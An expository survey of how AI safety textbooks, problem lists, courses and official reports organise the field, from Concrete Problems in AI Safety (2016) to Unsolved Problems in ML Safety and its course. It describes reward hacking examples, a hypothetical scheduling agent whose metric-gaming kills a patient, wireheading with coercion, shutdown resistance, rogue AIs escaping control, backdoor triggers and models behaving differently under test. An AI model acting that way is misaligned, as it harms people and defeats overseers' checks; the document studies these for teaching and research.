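# How AI safety textbooks and open handbooks divide the field

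## What a table of contents can say about risk

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm and what people can do to prevent it. For years, newcomers had to learn the field from research papers, forum posts and reading lists, but several groups have since written book-length introductions. These introductions cover much of the same ground but divide it into different chapters and order them differently. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, the textbook of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, opens with a chapter on possible catastrophes. *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024), an online handbook from the French Center for AI Safety, begins with the growth of AI capabilities and covers the dangers in its second chapter.

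The order of topics sometimes ranks the risks, with the worst danger first. But "primary risk" can mean the risk that authors discuss first, the one they give the most pages, or the one they think causes other risks. An outline (the division of a book or course into parts, chapters and sections, and their order) shows which risk comes first and roughly which gets the most pages. To find out which risk the authors think causes the others, one usually has to read the book.

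### The kinds of text

A problem list is a paper that divides a field into open research problems. Examples include *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), where ML stands for machine learning. These papers are meant for researchers looking for something to work on, so a list may omit a grave danger that has no workable research question and give a long entry to a modest one that has a good test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is a report-length problem list. It also sorts the priorities by policy area, presumably for officials who will fund the research or base regulation on it.

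A course syllabus lists topics and readings week by week, for students who have a teacher or discussion group to fill the gaps. The weeks are about the same length, so a syllabus tends to hide differences in emphasis that a book would show through chapter length. The teacher can change it every term.

A printed textbook has to make sense to someone reading it alone, and its text stays the same until the next edition. Hendrycks (2025), the print edition of the Center for AI Safety's book, is one example, though Hendrycks also offers the text as a web book, an audiobook and the reading for a course. An open online handbook covers similar topics, but its writers can revise it at any time. The draft of one Atlas chapter, *AI Safety Strategies Landscape*, was posted on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, with a request that readers point out any "major blind spot". A comparison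 of handbooks therefore has to give the date of each copy it uses.

Surveys summarize the published research on a subject for people who already work near it. They overlap with handbooks. *AI Safety Atlas Chapter 5* (2025), for example, is both a textbook chapter and a literature review of safety evaluations, which test what AI systems can do and tend to do.

Official reports are for policymakers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, and makes no specific policy recommendations. Shorter updates appear between editions. The second Key Update (2025) came out in November 2025, three months before the new edition. Because so many people contributed, the report's outline may not reflect any one person's ranking of the risks. Bengio and colleagues state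 at the front that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or the governments behind it.

### Four ways of dividing the field

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little human oversight, to book its operating theatres. The managers tell it to keep the average wait short. A long heart operation takes up a theatre for a whole day, when surgeons could do five short procedures instead, so the agent keeps postponing the heart operations. The average wait falls and the managers are pleased. In the eleventh week, a patient dies after the agent has postponed their operation four times. It then turns out that the software has an alarm for repeated postponements, but the supplier's engineers had switched it off because a rival product without one looked smoother.

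Where does this death belong in a textbook?

Some authors divide the field by source of harm. Misuse, or malicious use, is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. Accident risk is unintended harm from a badly designed or badly trained system. The hospital death is an accident, specifically a case of misalignment, because the agent pursued a goal its users did not intend, which was to keep the average short whatever the consequences. The same death would count as misuse if a clerk had taken money to push certain patients down the list.

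Some disasters are hard to place under a single chapter heading. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that sorting risks into misuse and accidents captures only the last step in a causal chain, and they proposed adding a "structural" perspective. Their best example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had turned the brake off. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The crash was both an accident and a product of competition, so an author with a separate chapter for each has to choose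 between them. Negligence is also hard to classify. In the comments under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader places negligent but unintended disasters between accident and misuse, while another replies that people readily call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

Introductions now often add a third heading, systemic risk, which is harm that arises from how AI interacts with institutions, markets or other systems, with no single agent at fault. Bengio and colleagues use the term for the results of widespread deployment across society and the economy, and they note that the EU's AI Act uses it differently, for large-scale harm from general-purpose models. A biological weapon built with a model's help would seem to fit the Act's definition, but Bengio and colleagues classify it as malicious use.

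A different scheme follows the steps of building a system and classifies failures by the step where something went wrong. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the chapter on development runs from specification through design and implementation to verification, the check that the system works as specified. Specification means stating what a system should do, as an objective or through feedback. The fault in the hospital lies there, because the managers asked for the wrong thing. The agent could also fail if the managers asked for urgent patients first but it learned from old records in which those patients happened to have the earliest referral dates. It might learn to go by the date. In another hospital, where urgent cases arrive late, it would then book theatres as competently as before but in the wrong order. This is goal misgeneralization, in which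 a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Grey and colleagues give specification and generalization a chapter each. Dividing by step helps whoever has to repair the system, but it doesn't show how bad the harm is, since a patient could die from either fault.

Authors can also divide the field by type of defence, as the third chapter of *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* does with its sections on monitoring, robustness, alignment and systemic safety. Monitoring means detecting hazards, misuse and unexpected abilities, and it would probably have saved the heart patient. A robust system behaves acceptably under attack or in unusual conditions, which would matter more if an epidemic filled the wards. Alignment means getting a system to pursue what people intend. Systemic safety is research that makes a system's surroundings safer,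 for instance by improving cybersecurity. Despite the name, it is not work on systemic risk, and it has little bearing on this death. Other authors have chapters on scalable oversight, which is the supervision of systems on tasks that people cannot check often or well (thousands of bookings a month, say), and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an output. Governance is also a defence, and covers the rules, institutions and agreements by which companies and states steer AI. A book organised by defence can discuss the same risk in every chapter without giving it a separate one.

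The same textbook also divides the field by academic discipline, with chapters on safety engineering, complex systems, ethics and collective action problems. A safety engineer would ask why one alarm was the only barrier between a booking rule and a death. A game theorist would ask why neither supplier could leave its alarm on without losing out, and an ethicist might first ask whether averaging is a fair way to combine waits.

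Real books mix these schemes, often within a few chapters, so many of their pages are not under a heading that names a risk. This limits what we can learn about risk by counting pages.

### Five signals of priority

Five features of an outline signal what its authors think matters: position, share of space, rank, explanatory role and omission. Some are visible in the table of contents, others only in the text. The chapter on risks by Bengio and colleagues is convenient for trying them out.

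The table of contents lists malicious use first, then malfunctions, then systemic risks. Their page counts follow the same order, with 26 pages for malicious use, 13 for malfunctions and 12 for systemic risks. However, the longest of the eight subsections is on loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path back. It has eight pages, while the subsections on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons have seven each. Malicious use gets the most pages overall because it has four subsections and the other two headings have two each. Any comparison of page counts should therefore specify whether it uses main headings or subsections.

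A subject's rank in a table of contents is whether it gets a chapter, a section or a subsection. In the official report, loss of control is a subsection under malfunctions, next to fabricated information and faulty code. The nearest equivalent in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* is "rogue AIs", the Center for AI Safety's name for systems that escape human control and pursue their own goals. This subject has its own section, at the same level as malicious use, so the textbook presents it as a threat in its own right, while the official report presents loss of control as an extreme kind of product failure.

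A risk's explanatory role is the part it plays in an author's account of other risks. Grey and colleagues sort risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. Competitive pressure between developers ranks low in their account but has a large explanatory role, because they treat it as amplifying all three.

Omissions are the hardest part of a table of contents to interpret. The 2025 edition of the official report covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, but the 2026 edition omits them. Its writers explain that they narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities to complement other assessments, such as that of a United Nations panel, so the omission doesn't show that they think these harms trivial. Most authors give no reason for what they leave out, and a gap might come from a lack of expertise or a page limit as easily as from a judgement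 about importance.

The signals can also point to different risks within one book. Here is an invented one of 200 pages.

| Chapter | Pages |
|---|---|
| 1. How AI systems work | 30 |
| 2. Misuse | 20 |
| 3. Misalignment | 70 |
| 4. Systemic risk | 25 |
| 5. Technical defences | 35 |
| 6. Governance | 20 |

Misuse is the primary risk if we go by chapter order, since Chapter 1 is not about a risk. Misalignment is primary if we go by length, since it takes up 70 of the 115 pages (61 per cent) in the three risk chapters. Suppose the author also argues in Chapter 4 that competition between companies is why they release misaligned systems and skimp on guards against misuse. Systemic risk would then be primary in the sense that it explains the other two. Three readers could therefore each name a different primary risk without misreading the book.

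Researchers have long used such counts to study school textbooks. *According to the Book* presents a page-by-page inventory of hundreds of mathematics and science textbooks from over forty countries. In *UNESCO Guidebook on Textbook Research and Textbook Revision*, Pingel discusses a measurement of how much European content Spanish textbooks contained. The books all followed the same curriculum, but their authors gave different weight to national history. Pingel accepts such numbers as evidence of emphasis, but he argues that only a qualitative reading can settle whether a book heavy on national history also takes a nationalistic standpoint. Similarly, the invented book may spend 70 pages on misalignment because its author fears misalignment most, or just because misalignment takes longer to explain than fraud.

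### Teaching order and ranking

The rules teachers use to order their material don't rank topics by importance or danger. England's Department for Education tells new teachers to secure foundational concepts before pupils meet the content that builds on them. Florida Gulf Coast University's *Sequence* discusses whether the order should follow the logic of the subject or the way people process knowledge, and lists simple to complex, whole to part and chronological among the options. Texas Tech University's *Content Sequencing in Instructional Design* (2017) adds concrete to abstract and general to specific.

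Teaching considerations explain much of the order of topics in AI safety textbooks. Grey and colleagues put capabilities before risks because the chapter on risks starts from the claim that capabilities will keep growing, and readers need the argument for that claim to judge what follows. Misuse is an easy risk to start with because everyone understands a criminal with a tool, whereas goal misgeneralization requires some idea of how training works. An author going from concrete to abstract would put misuse first even while thinking misalignment far worse.

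Authors may also order chapters to persuade. A sceptical reader who already accepts that swindlers use AI may read on to a chapter on loss of control, but might have stopped if that chapter had come first. In Manifund's *AI Safety Atlas*, a pitch to funders, the project team hopes to move the "Overton window", the range of opinions that the public takes seriously, by setting out immediate and long-term risks together. Strength of evidence may also affect the order. In their official report, Bengio and colleagues write that the evidence on AI-generated media is now robust, while the evidence on risks from future capabilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Their chapter on risks opens with AI-generated content and crime, which fits an order by strength of evidence at least as well as one by severity.

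A topic's position is still some evidence of how important the author thinks it is, especially when there are teaching reasons to put it elsewhere. Almost any teacher would open with misuse, so we learn little from that choice. Deceptive AI systems are a hard and contested subject, unfamiliar to most newcomers. If an author opens with them anyway, and the later chapters don't depend on that material, it is much more likely that the author put it first because of its importance.

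## 2016: "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the courses that copied its list

Before 2016, students who looked up the dangers of AI in a textbook usually found a few pages near the end. The dominant university text was *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. It was in use at 1,200 universities, according to *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of very advanced AI.

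Section 26.3 of the textbook's third edition lists six risks. People might lose their jobs, have too much or too little leisure, or stop feeling unique. They might put AI to bad uses, or find that nobody is accountable for what it does. These five risks get one or two paragraphs each. The end of the human race comes last but gets the most space, three and a half pages, which is still very little in a book of more than a thousand. Burton, Koenig and colleagues (2017) called the section a "brief overview" in *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses*, and they knew of only a small number of courses on AI ethics. *Social and Ethical Consequences*, a section in the closing chapter of another textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, admits that it can only "skim the surface" of the issues.

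Russell and Norvig used those pages to explain why AI might be more dangerous than ordinary software. A system might misread its situation, as when a missile defence system detects an attack that isn't happening. Its designers might give it the wrong goal. If they told it to minimize human suffering, it might kill everyone, since without humans there is no suffering. Or it might learn to behave in ways nobody intended, which they considered the most serious possibility.

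A broader agenda, written for researchers rather than students, appeared in 2015. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) starts with the economy, then covers law and ethics, including autonomous weapons, privacy and liability for self-driving cars. Computer science comes third, under four headings. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements, and validity means making sure that those requirements don't lead to unwanted behaviour. Security keeps intruders from manipulating the system, and control lets people correct it once it is running. The paper uses the same four headings for long-term research, where it discusses systems that might resist shutdown. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter based on the document.

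Their example for validity comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook. A robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible keeps emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. It meets its requirement, but the requirement should have been about how clean the floor is.

### Sorting accidents by where the design failed

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is much narrower and covers only accidents, in the sense of unintended harm from poor design. Its six authors, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, remarked in passing that public discussions often used "AI safety" to mean preventing such accidents.

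"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" starts its argument with three trends that seemed likely to make accidents more important. More systems were using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Systems and their surroundings were becoming more complex, so there was more that a system could damage and there were more loopholes it could find. Systems were also acting with less supervision. A program that only makes recommendations can do limited harm, but one that runs an industrial plant might do harm before anyone can step in.

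Amodei and colleagues argued that the same mistakes turn up in unrelated tasks and probably have general causes, so preventing accidents takes a research field and not only more careful designers. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so a solution for one might work for the other.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design process went wrong. The designer of a learning system gives it an objective function, a formula that scores its performance, and training pushes the system towards higher scores. If the formula is wrong, even a perfect learner can do harm. Sometimes the designer knows how to judge the system's work correctly but can't do so often, because each judgement takes hours of a person's time. In other cases the objective is correct but the system learns badly, for instance because it has too little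 data. The paper derives five research problems from these three kinds of failure and illustrates them with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

### The cleaning robot's five problems

"Avoiding negative side effects" concerns a wrong objective. A robot earns a reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot loses nothing by knocking it over. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered a general penalty for changing the environment, which is hard to write. If the robot loses points for every difference between the room now and the room at the start, it has a reason to stop people from moving their own chairs. A better baseline is how the room would look if the robot had stood still, but standing still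 can also do damage if the robot is carrying something heavy.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also discusses a penalty on a robot's influence over its surroundings, which information theorists can measure in bits. A button that cuts off power to a million homes counts as only one bit, because the robot can either press it or not. The penalty could even lead the robot to smash a vase now to remove the option of smashing it later.

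"Avoiding reward hacking" also concerns a wrong objective, but here the robot gets a high score without doing what the designer wanted. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make more messes, much like Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner. If a designer notices that robots that clean well use a lot of bleach and rewards the robot for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target. Capping the total reward doesn't stop the robot from closing its eyes. Designers could plant a loophole and watch whether the robot exploits it, although a sufficiently capable system might recognise the trap.

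The "scalable oversight" problem arises when the designer can judge the work correctly but not often enough. A cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones. Its owner could grade it accurately after inspecting the office for a few hours, but couldn't do so after every training run. Amodei and colleagues suggested showing the robot its true reward only occasionally and letting it learn which easier-to-check signals predict that reward. It might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" usually predicts the detailed grade. Hiding dirt under the rug would make the answer a worse predictor, so the robot would have a reason not to do it. As a first experiment, they proposed revealing the reward on a random 10 per cent of attempts in a simple control task and checking whether the system still learned nearly as fast.

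"Safe exploration" is the problem of avoiding harm while a system learns. The robot has to try different ways of mopping, but it shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Programmers can forbid a few known dangers, for example by making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but they can't list everything that might go wrong on a power grid. One alternative is to let the system experiment freely only where it can recover from mistakes, as a helicopter can when it is high in the air.

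Finally, "robustness to distributional shift" is about how a system behaves in conditions that differ from those in training. A robot that has never seen a pet might try to wash one with soap. A system might also be wrongly confident, so nobody checks its work.

Amodei and colleagues reviewed a partial remedy that gives training examples different weights. Each example gets the weight p*(x)/p₀(x), where p₀(x) is how often situation x came up in training and p*(x) is how often it comes up in use. Suppose 90 per cent of the robot's training was on carpet and 10 per cent on tiles, and it now works in a building with half of each. A carpet example gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, about 0.56, and a tile example gets 0.5/0.1, which is 5. The method assumes that the right way to clean a given floor is the same in both buildings, which Amodei and colleagues called untestable. It can't help with the pet,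 because pets never came up in training and the formula would divide by zero.

The sections on the five problems also differ in purpose. Amodei and colleagues mostly reviewed a large existing literature on safe exploration and distributional shift. They had less to review on side effects and reward hacking, and explored new ideas there. The length of each section is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous they thought the problem was.

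### What the paper left out

Amodei and colleagues made clear that they were covering only part of the field. They wrote that they "strongly support" work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, and near the end of the paper they added abuse and transparency to the list of related problems they had not covered. In a footnote they distinguished security from abuse, which later textbooks call misuse. It is a security problem if a criminal fools a face recognition system, but abuse if the criminal trains an AI system to break into websites.

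"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" leaves out superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Much of the public debate about accidents had been about superintelligent systems with badly specified goals. The paper argues that such scenarios are unnecessary for a useful discussion and encourage imprecise speculation, and it aims for problems that researchers could already test. However, it keeps some ideas from people who worried about superintelligence, such as wireheading, in which a system tampers with the source of its own reward. If that source is a person, the system may have a reason to coerce or harm them.

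These limits are reasonable in a problem list, but they matter more when a teacher uses the list as an outline of AI safety. Amodei and colleagues introduced each of their three kinds of failure by saying what "the designer" had or hadn't specified. If students see only the five problems, the field looks like the study of designers' mistakes. In the hospital example, the managers' instruction would fall under a wrong objective, but no heading would cover the supplier that disabled its alarm or the clerk who took bribes. Nor would any cover a government that used AI to suppress its opponents.

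Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, tested three of the five headings against real cases. They put the fatal Uber crash under safe exploration because the company was developing its car on public roads. The test driver was looking at a phone, and managers rarely used the means they had to review drivers' behaviour afterwards. American investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture", a cause that a designer who studied only exploration algorithms would have missed.

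Raji and Dobbe chose the Netflix Prize as their example of side effects. This contest to improve the company's film recommendations led to a lawsuit over the exposure of customers' viewing records, and they doubted that Netflix would have made concessions without the legal pressure. A company may knowingly accept a harm because it falls on other people, and then a better objective function won't help unless someone makes the company use it.

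Some evidence favours starting a course with accidents rather than attackers, though. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, went through 92 incidents in a public database and found some malicious intent in only eight. But the count doesn't measure how bad each incident was, and an incident without malice can still be the fault of a company's management, as at Uber. Williams and Yampolskiy called the 2016 paper a "landmark" and repeated its five problems, but they combined them with older research on how whole organisations fail. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common measure of a model's accuracy, goes further and argues that nobody can call a component safe without knowing the system around it.

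### Who took over the list

The paper was easy to teach because it had five named problems and a robot that was easy to picture, and lecturers who wanted a class on safety had few alternatives. The closest copy of its outline is Simon Fraser University's *Concrete AI Safety Problems*, an undated page of notes for an AI course. The page has a heading for each of the five problems, in the original order. It also illustrates one of the paper's ideas with simple arithmetic. The robot gets 100 points for picking up a box and 100 for moving it to a storage room, so it scores 200 whether or not it breaks a vase on the way. If it loses 10 points for breaking the vase, that route scores 190, so the robot goes around the vase.

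The notes leave out the paper's list of related problems, so they don't tell students that privacy, abuse and policy are also part of the subject. They also give a different reason for not discussing superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues had called such scenarios unnecessary and prone to imprecision, whereas the notes say that to many people they seem "more science-fiction than science". For two of the five problems, scalable oversight and distributional shift, the notes only refer students to the original paper.

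The autumn 2022 slides for Carnegie Mellon University's *Machine Learning in Production*, a software engineering course, use the list more loosely, as an introduction to a safety lecture organized mainly around engineering. The lecturers cite the 2016 paper near the start but assign a different one, on self-driving cars, as the reading. Side effects and reward hacking come under "The AI Alignment Problem", and the other three problems share a single slide called "Other Challenges". The lecturers then say that alignment is "not a real concern" for the kinds of products in their course. Most of the remaining slides are about robustness and safety engineering, including hazard analysis, which means working out in advance what could go wrong and how to prevent it.

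Stanford's *CS 521* (2018), a seminar with weekly guest speakers, covered much of the same material without following the list of five problems. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, spoke about training systems when good human evaluation is expensive, which is close to scalable oversight. The seminar also dealt with attackers, companies and governments. Its subjects included attacks on image classifiers, data confidentiality and car companies' interests in regulation, and a justice of California's Supreme Court discussed how governments might regulate artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

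*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, reorganised the list in another way. It introduced small test environments, laid out like board games, in which an agent moves from square to square. In each one the agent sees a reward, R, while a hidden score, R*, measures what the researchers want. In the paper, a problem is one of specification if R and R* differ, and one of robustness if they are the same and the agent still has trouble.

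In one environment, the agent has to water tomatoes and earns points for each plant that looks watered. It can also step onto a square with a bucket, which makes every plant look watered while the real ones dry out. Its reward R is then as high as possible, but R* is low. Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms on the environments for a million steps each. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden score in the specification problems. The researchers had expected this, because neither algorithm had any way to learn what they really wanted.

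Leike and colleagues list eight problems, four of specification and four of robustness. They kept four of the original five and added interruption, absent supervisors, self-modification and adversaries. They left out scalable oversight because it was hard to build as a board game, not because they thought it unimportant. Amodei and colleagues had avoided discussing superintelligence, but Leike and colleagues chose their problems with AGI in mind. The same headings can therefore appear in outlines by people with quite different concerns.

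| Problem in 2016 | Leike and colleagues (2017) | Carnegie Mellon slides (2022) | Simon Fraser notes (undated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Specification | Alignment | Explained |
| Reward hacking | Specification, as "reward gaming" | Alignment | Explained |
| Scalable oversight | Left out | "Other Challenges" | Heading only |
| Safe exploration | Robustness | "Other Challenges" | Explained |
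| Distributional shift | Robustness | "Other Challenges", as "drift" | Heading only |

### The five headings in 2025 and 2026

Scalable oversight did worst in these early adaptations but has lasted best of the headings, and the AI Safety Atlas has a whole chapter on it. In 2016 the main worry was that good checking took too long. One likely reason the heading has lasted is that AI systems now produce work, such as long computer programs, that even experts struggle to check.

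Both books cover distributional shift under broader names. The Atlas has a chapter on generalization, and *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* has a section on robustness, a heading also used in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. The same textbook covers reward hacking, a separate problem in "Concrete Problems," as "proxy gaming" within its section on rogue AIs. Neither book has a chapter on side effects or safe exploration.

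The word "accident" has also come to cover less. In 2016 it covered all five problems, including a robot that deliberately closes its eyes to earn a reward. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has only a subsection on accidents and treats them as separate from both misuse and misalignment. It uses the word for harm that people or AI systems cause without realizing it, such as the loss of the Mariner 1 spacecraft because of a missing hyphen. A system that knowingly acts against its developers' intentions is misaligned, so a robot that understood what its owners wanted and closed its eyes anyway would now be classed under misalignment.

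## 2021 to 2022: "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" and the course built on it

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) offers "a revised and expanded collection of concrete problems", written "with the benefit of five years of hindsight" after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both papers. They were joined on the second by Nicholas Carlini of Google and Dan Hendrycks of Berkeley, who later became director of the Center for AI Safety.

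Some of the revision reflects changes in the technology. In 2016 the typical worry was a robot that learned from rewards. By 2021 companies were training very large models on text and images from the internet, and these models could do things that nobody had planned. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, for example, picked up arithmetic as its developers made it larger. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" gives such unexpected abilities as an example of a problem that the earlier list could not have contained.

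"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" also dropped the restriction to accidents. It defined ML safety as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and on rare but extreme events. This definition includes work on risks from attackers, thieves and badly informed governments.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" opens with three reasons for danger: people start safety work too late, machine learning systems are unusually hard to understand, and competitors cut corners. On timing, it cites a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense, which estimated that about 75 per cent of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. On competition, it cites the 737 MAX, which Boeing designed in a hurry to keep pace with a rival. Two crashes of the plane killed 346 people. Competition is therefore a large part of how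 the introduction explains the danger, but none of the research problems that follow is about reducing it.

### Four areas and twelve problems

The list has twelve problems in four areas. The first area, robustness, has two problems. One is coping with "black swans", rare events with extreme effects, such as the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to odd prices and wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes. Models also have to handle more ordinary rare events. A self-driving car, for example, has to ignore a stop sign on somebody's shirt. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" calls for tests with "wild" changes in conditions, because the "mild" changes used in tests at the time reduced models' accuracy only a little. It also mentions agents that carry out the wrong task competently, like a digital assistant that can pay for a flight but picks the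 wrong destination.

The other robustness problem is attackers. Most researchers were studying attackers who can change an image only very slightly, but malware writers can change their software as much as they like, as long as the detector misses it.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" lists three problems under monitoring. The first is anomaly detection, which means noticing unusual inputs or uses and warning the operators, with few enough false alarms that they don't start ignoring the warnings. The second is "representative outputs", which means that a model's statements should match the information it has. Rain should fall on 70 per cent of the days for which it forecasts a 70 per cent chance, and it shouldn't output claims that its own information indicates are false. The third is hidden functionality. An attacker could tamper with the training data of a face recognition system so that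 it opens the door to anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery. A model may also have dangerous abilities that its developers haven't found, and it may behave differently under test, as Volkswagen's cars did during emissions checks, although engineers had programmed the cars to do so.

Alignment is the largest area, with five problems:

- Value learning is the attempt to give systems objectives that capture things like wellbeing, which are harder to measure than clicks.
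- Translating values into action deals with the gap between knowing what is good and doing it.
- Proxy gaming is what the 2016 list called reward hacking. In a boat racing game, one agent got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats.
- Value clarification would use AI to help people work out what they ought to want. The paper suggests starting with a system that can do well in a philosophy olympiad.
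- Unintended consequences covers harm that neither the designer nor the system was aiming at. Proposed remedies include agents that prefer actions they can undo.

Research on systemic safety uses machine learning to protect the setting in which AI systems operate, and it covers two problems. The first is improving cybersecurity, which matters because an attacker can take over an AI system through the ordinary software around it. The second is giving institutions better forecasts and advice, which matters because institutions will direct the most powerful systems. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" points out that misunderstandings during the Cold War nearly led to catastrophe even though nuclear weapons were dependable machines. This area was the last to get a settled name. The June 2022 version of the paper uses "Systemic Safety" in the section heading but "External Safety" in the abstract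 and the tables.

The area does not include laws and treaties. The paper calls policy work integral to safe deployment, but keeps to technical projects because most of its expected readers were technical researchers.

### What became of the 2016 headings

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" describes its relation to the older list only in general terms, saying that robustness and parts of alignment extend themes from 2016. Comparing the contents of the two shows the relation in more detail.

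| Problem in 2016 | Nearest place in the 2021 list |
|---|---|
| Side effects | Alignment, as "unintended consequences" |
| Reward hacking | Alignment, as "proxy gaming" |
| Distributional shift | Robustness, as "black swans and tail risks" |
| Scalable oversight | No heading; a suggestion under proxy gaming |
| Safe exploration | No heading; some advice under unintended consequences |

Part of distributional shift also went to monitoring, since an anomaly detector can flag when a system faces conditions it isn't equipped to handle. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" keeps only one idea from scalable oversight, that future systems might check statements people can't verify in a reasonable time. Safe exploration is reduced to the advice that agents should act cautiously and obey constraints.

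"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" doesn't explain why it dropped these two headings. It says it focuses on problems that remained unsolved, but nobody had solved scalable oversight by 2021. It may have dropped that heading because honest models and better monitoring seemed to cover most of the problem.

The additions cover cases that didn't fit the 2016 list. In the hospital example, the case of the clerk who takes bribes to reorder the waiting list would now fall under monitoring, which is meant to detect malicious use. The case of the supplier that switched off its alarm to match a competitor still doesn't fit under any heading.

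### The authors' own priorities

An appendix to the paper rates each of the twelve problems from one to three dots on importance, neglect and tractability (how much progress researchers can expect).

All three monitoring problems, value learning and proxy gaming have three dots for importance, which means that progress on them would directly reduce the more plausible risks of permanent catastrophe. Robustness comes first in the list, but neither of its problems has three dots. Alignment has the most problems and monitoring has the highest importance ratings, so the order, the number of problems and the ratings each favour a different area.

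The neglect ratings suggest why robustness still came first. Adversarial robustness, which concerns resistance to attackers, has a single dot, the rating the appendix reserves for the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. A paper for machine learning researchers could reasonably begin with what they already knew and then move to less familiar subjects like value clarification. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" describes its ratings as only a rough sketch, and they rate defences rather than risks. Still, it would be wrong to infer from the order that robustness mattered most to the authors. The Center for AI Safety's textbook later put monitoring first.

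### Slices of cheese

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" includes, near its end, a drawing of the Swiss cheese model, which safety engineers use to illustrate layered protection. Each slice of cheese represents a defence, in this case an area of safety research, and has holes in it. If a hazard gets through a hole in one slice, the next will probably stop it, so it causes harm only when holes in all the slices line up.

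"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" argues that no area is enough by itself. Even if researchers give a system aligned objectives, a black swan could still lead it to pursue the wrong goal, and an attacker could take over the computer it runs on. People would still have to watch for malicious users and unexpected abilities.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) describes a measure of reliability that shows how much layers can add. A safeguard that works with probability p has k "nines" of reliability, where k = −log₁₀(1 − p). One that works 90 per cent of the time has one nine, and one that works 99.99 per cent of the time has four. If each of four layers stops 90 per cent of hazards and the layers fail independently, a hazard gets through all of them with probability 0.1⁴, or once in 10,000 times, so the whole system has four nines.

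Independence between the layers is a strong assumption, though. If one hazard in twenty can defeat all four layers at once, perhaps because it comes from an attacker who has studied them, the system lets through at least 5 per cent of hazards and has at most about 1.3 nines of reliability. Such failures are to be expected if the four problems are, as "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" puts it, "interconnected and interdependent". The paper's example is anomaly detection, which helps to catch proxy gaming and cyberattacks and also triggers emergency shutdowns, so a bad anomaly detector would weaken several layers. The paper also describes its picture of the layers as highly simplified.

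### From list to course

In 2022 the Center for AI Safety turned the list into a free online course, *Introduction to ML Safety*, with lectures, readings and assignments. According to *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, Hendrycks had been working on it for eight months. The announcement argues that newcomers make little progress with only a list of posts and papers to read. It also says that most existing material was for readers unusually open to the idea that AI poses an existential risk, one that could permanently cut short humanity's potential. The new course was for people who knew machine learning and might not share that concern.

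At its launch the course had seven sections:

1. Background
2. Hazard Analysis
3. Robustness
4. Monitoring
5. Alignment
6. Systemic Safety
7. Additional Existential Risk Discussion

The course covered the four areas in the same order as the paper, after a review of deep learning and a unit on safety engineering. The safety engineering unit taught how engineers in other industries break risks down and investigate accidents. The course's creators thought the general lessons applied to AI despite its many differences from cars, aircraft and other software, and that industries facing determined enemies, such as defence and information security, were especially relevant.

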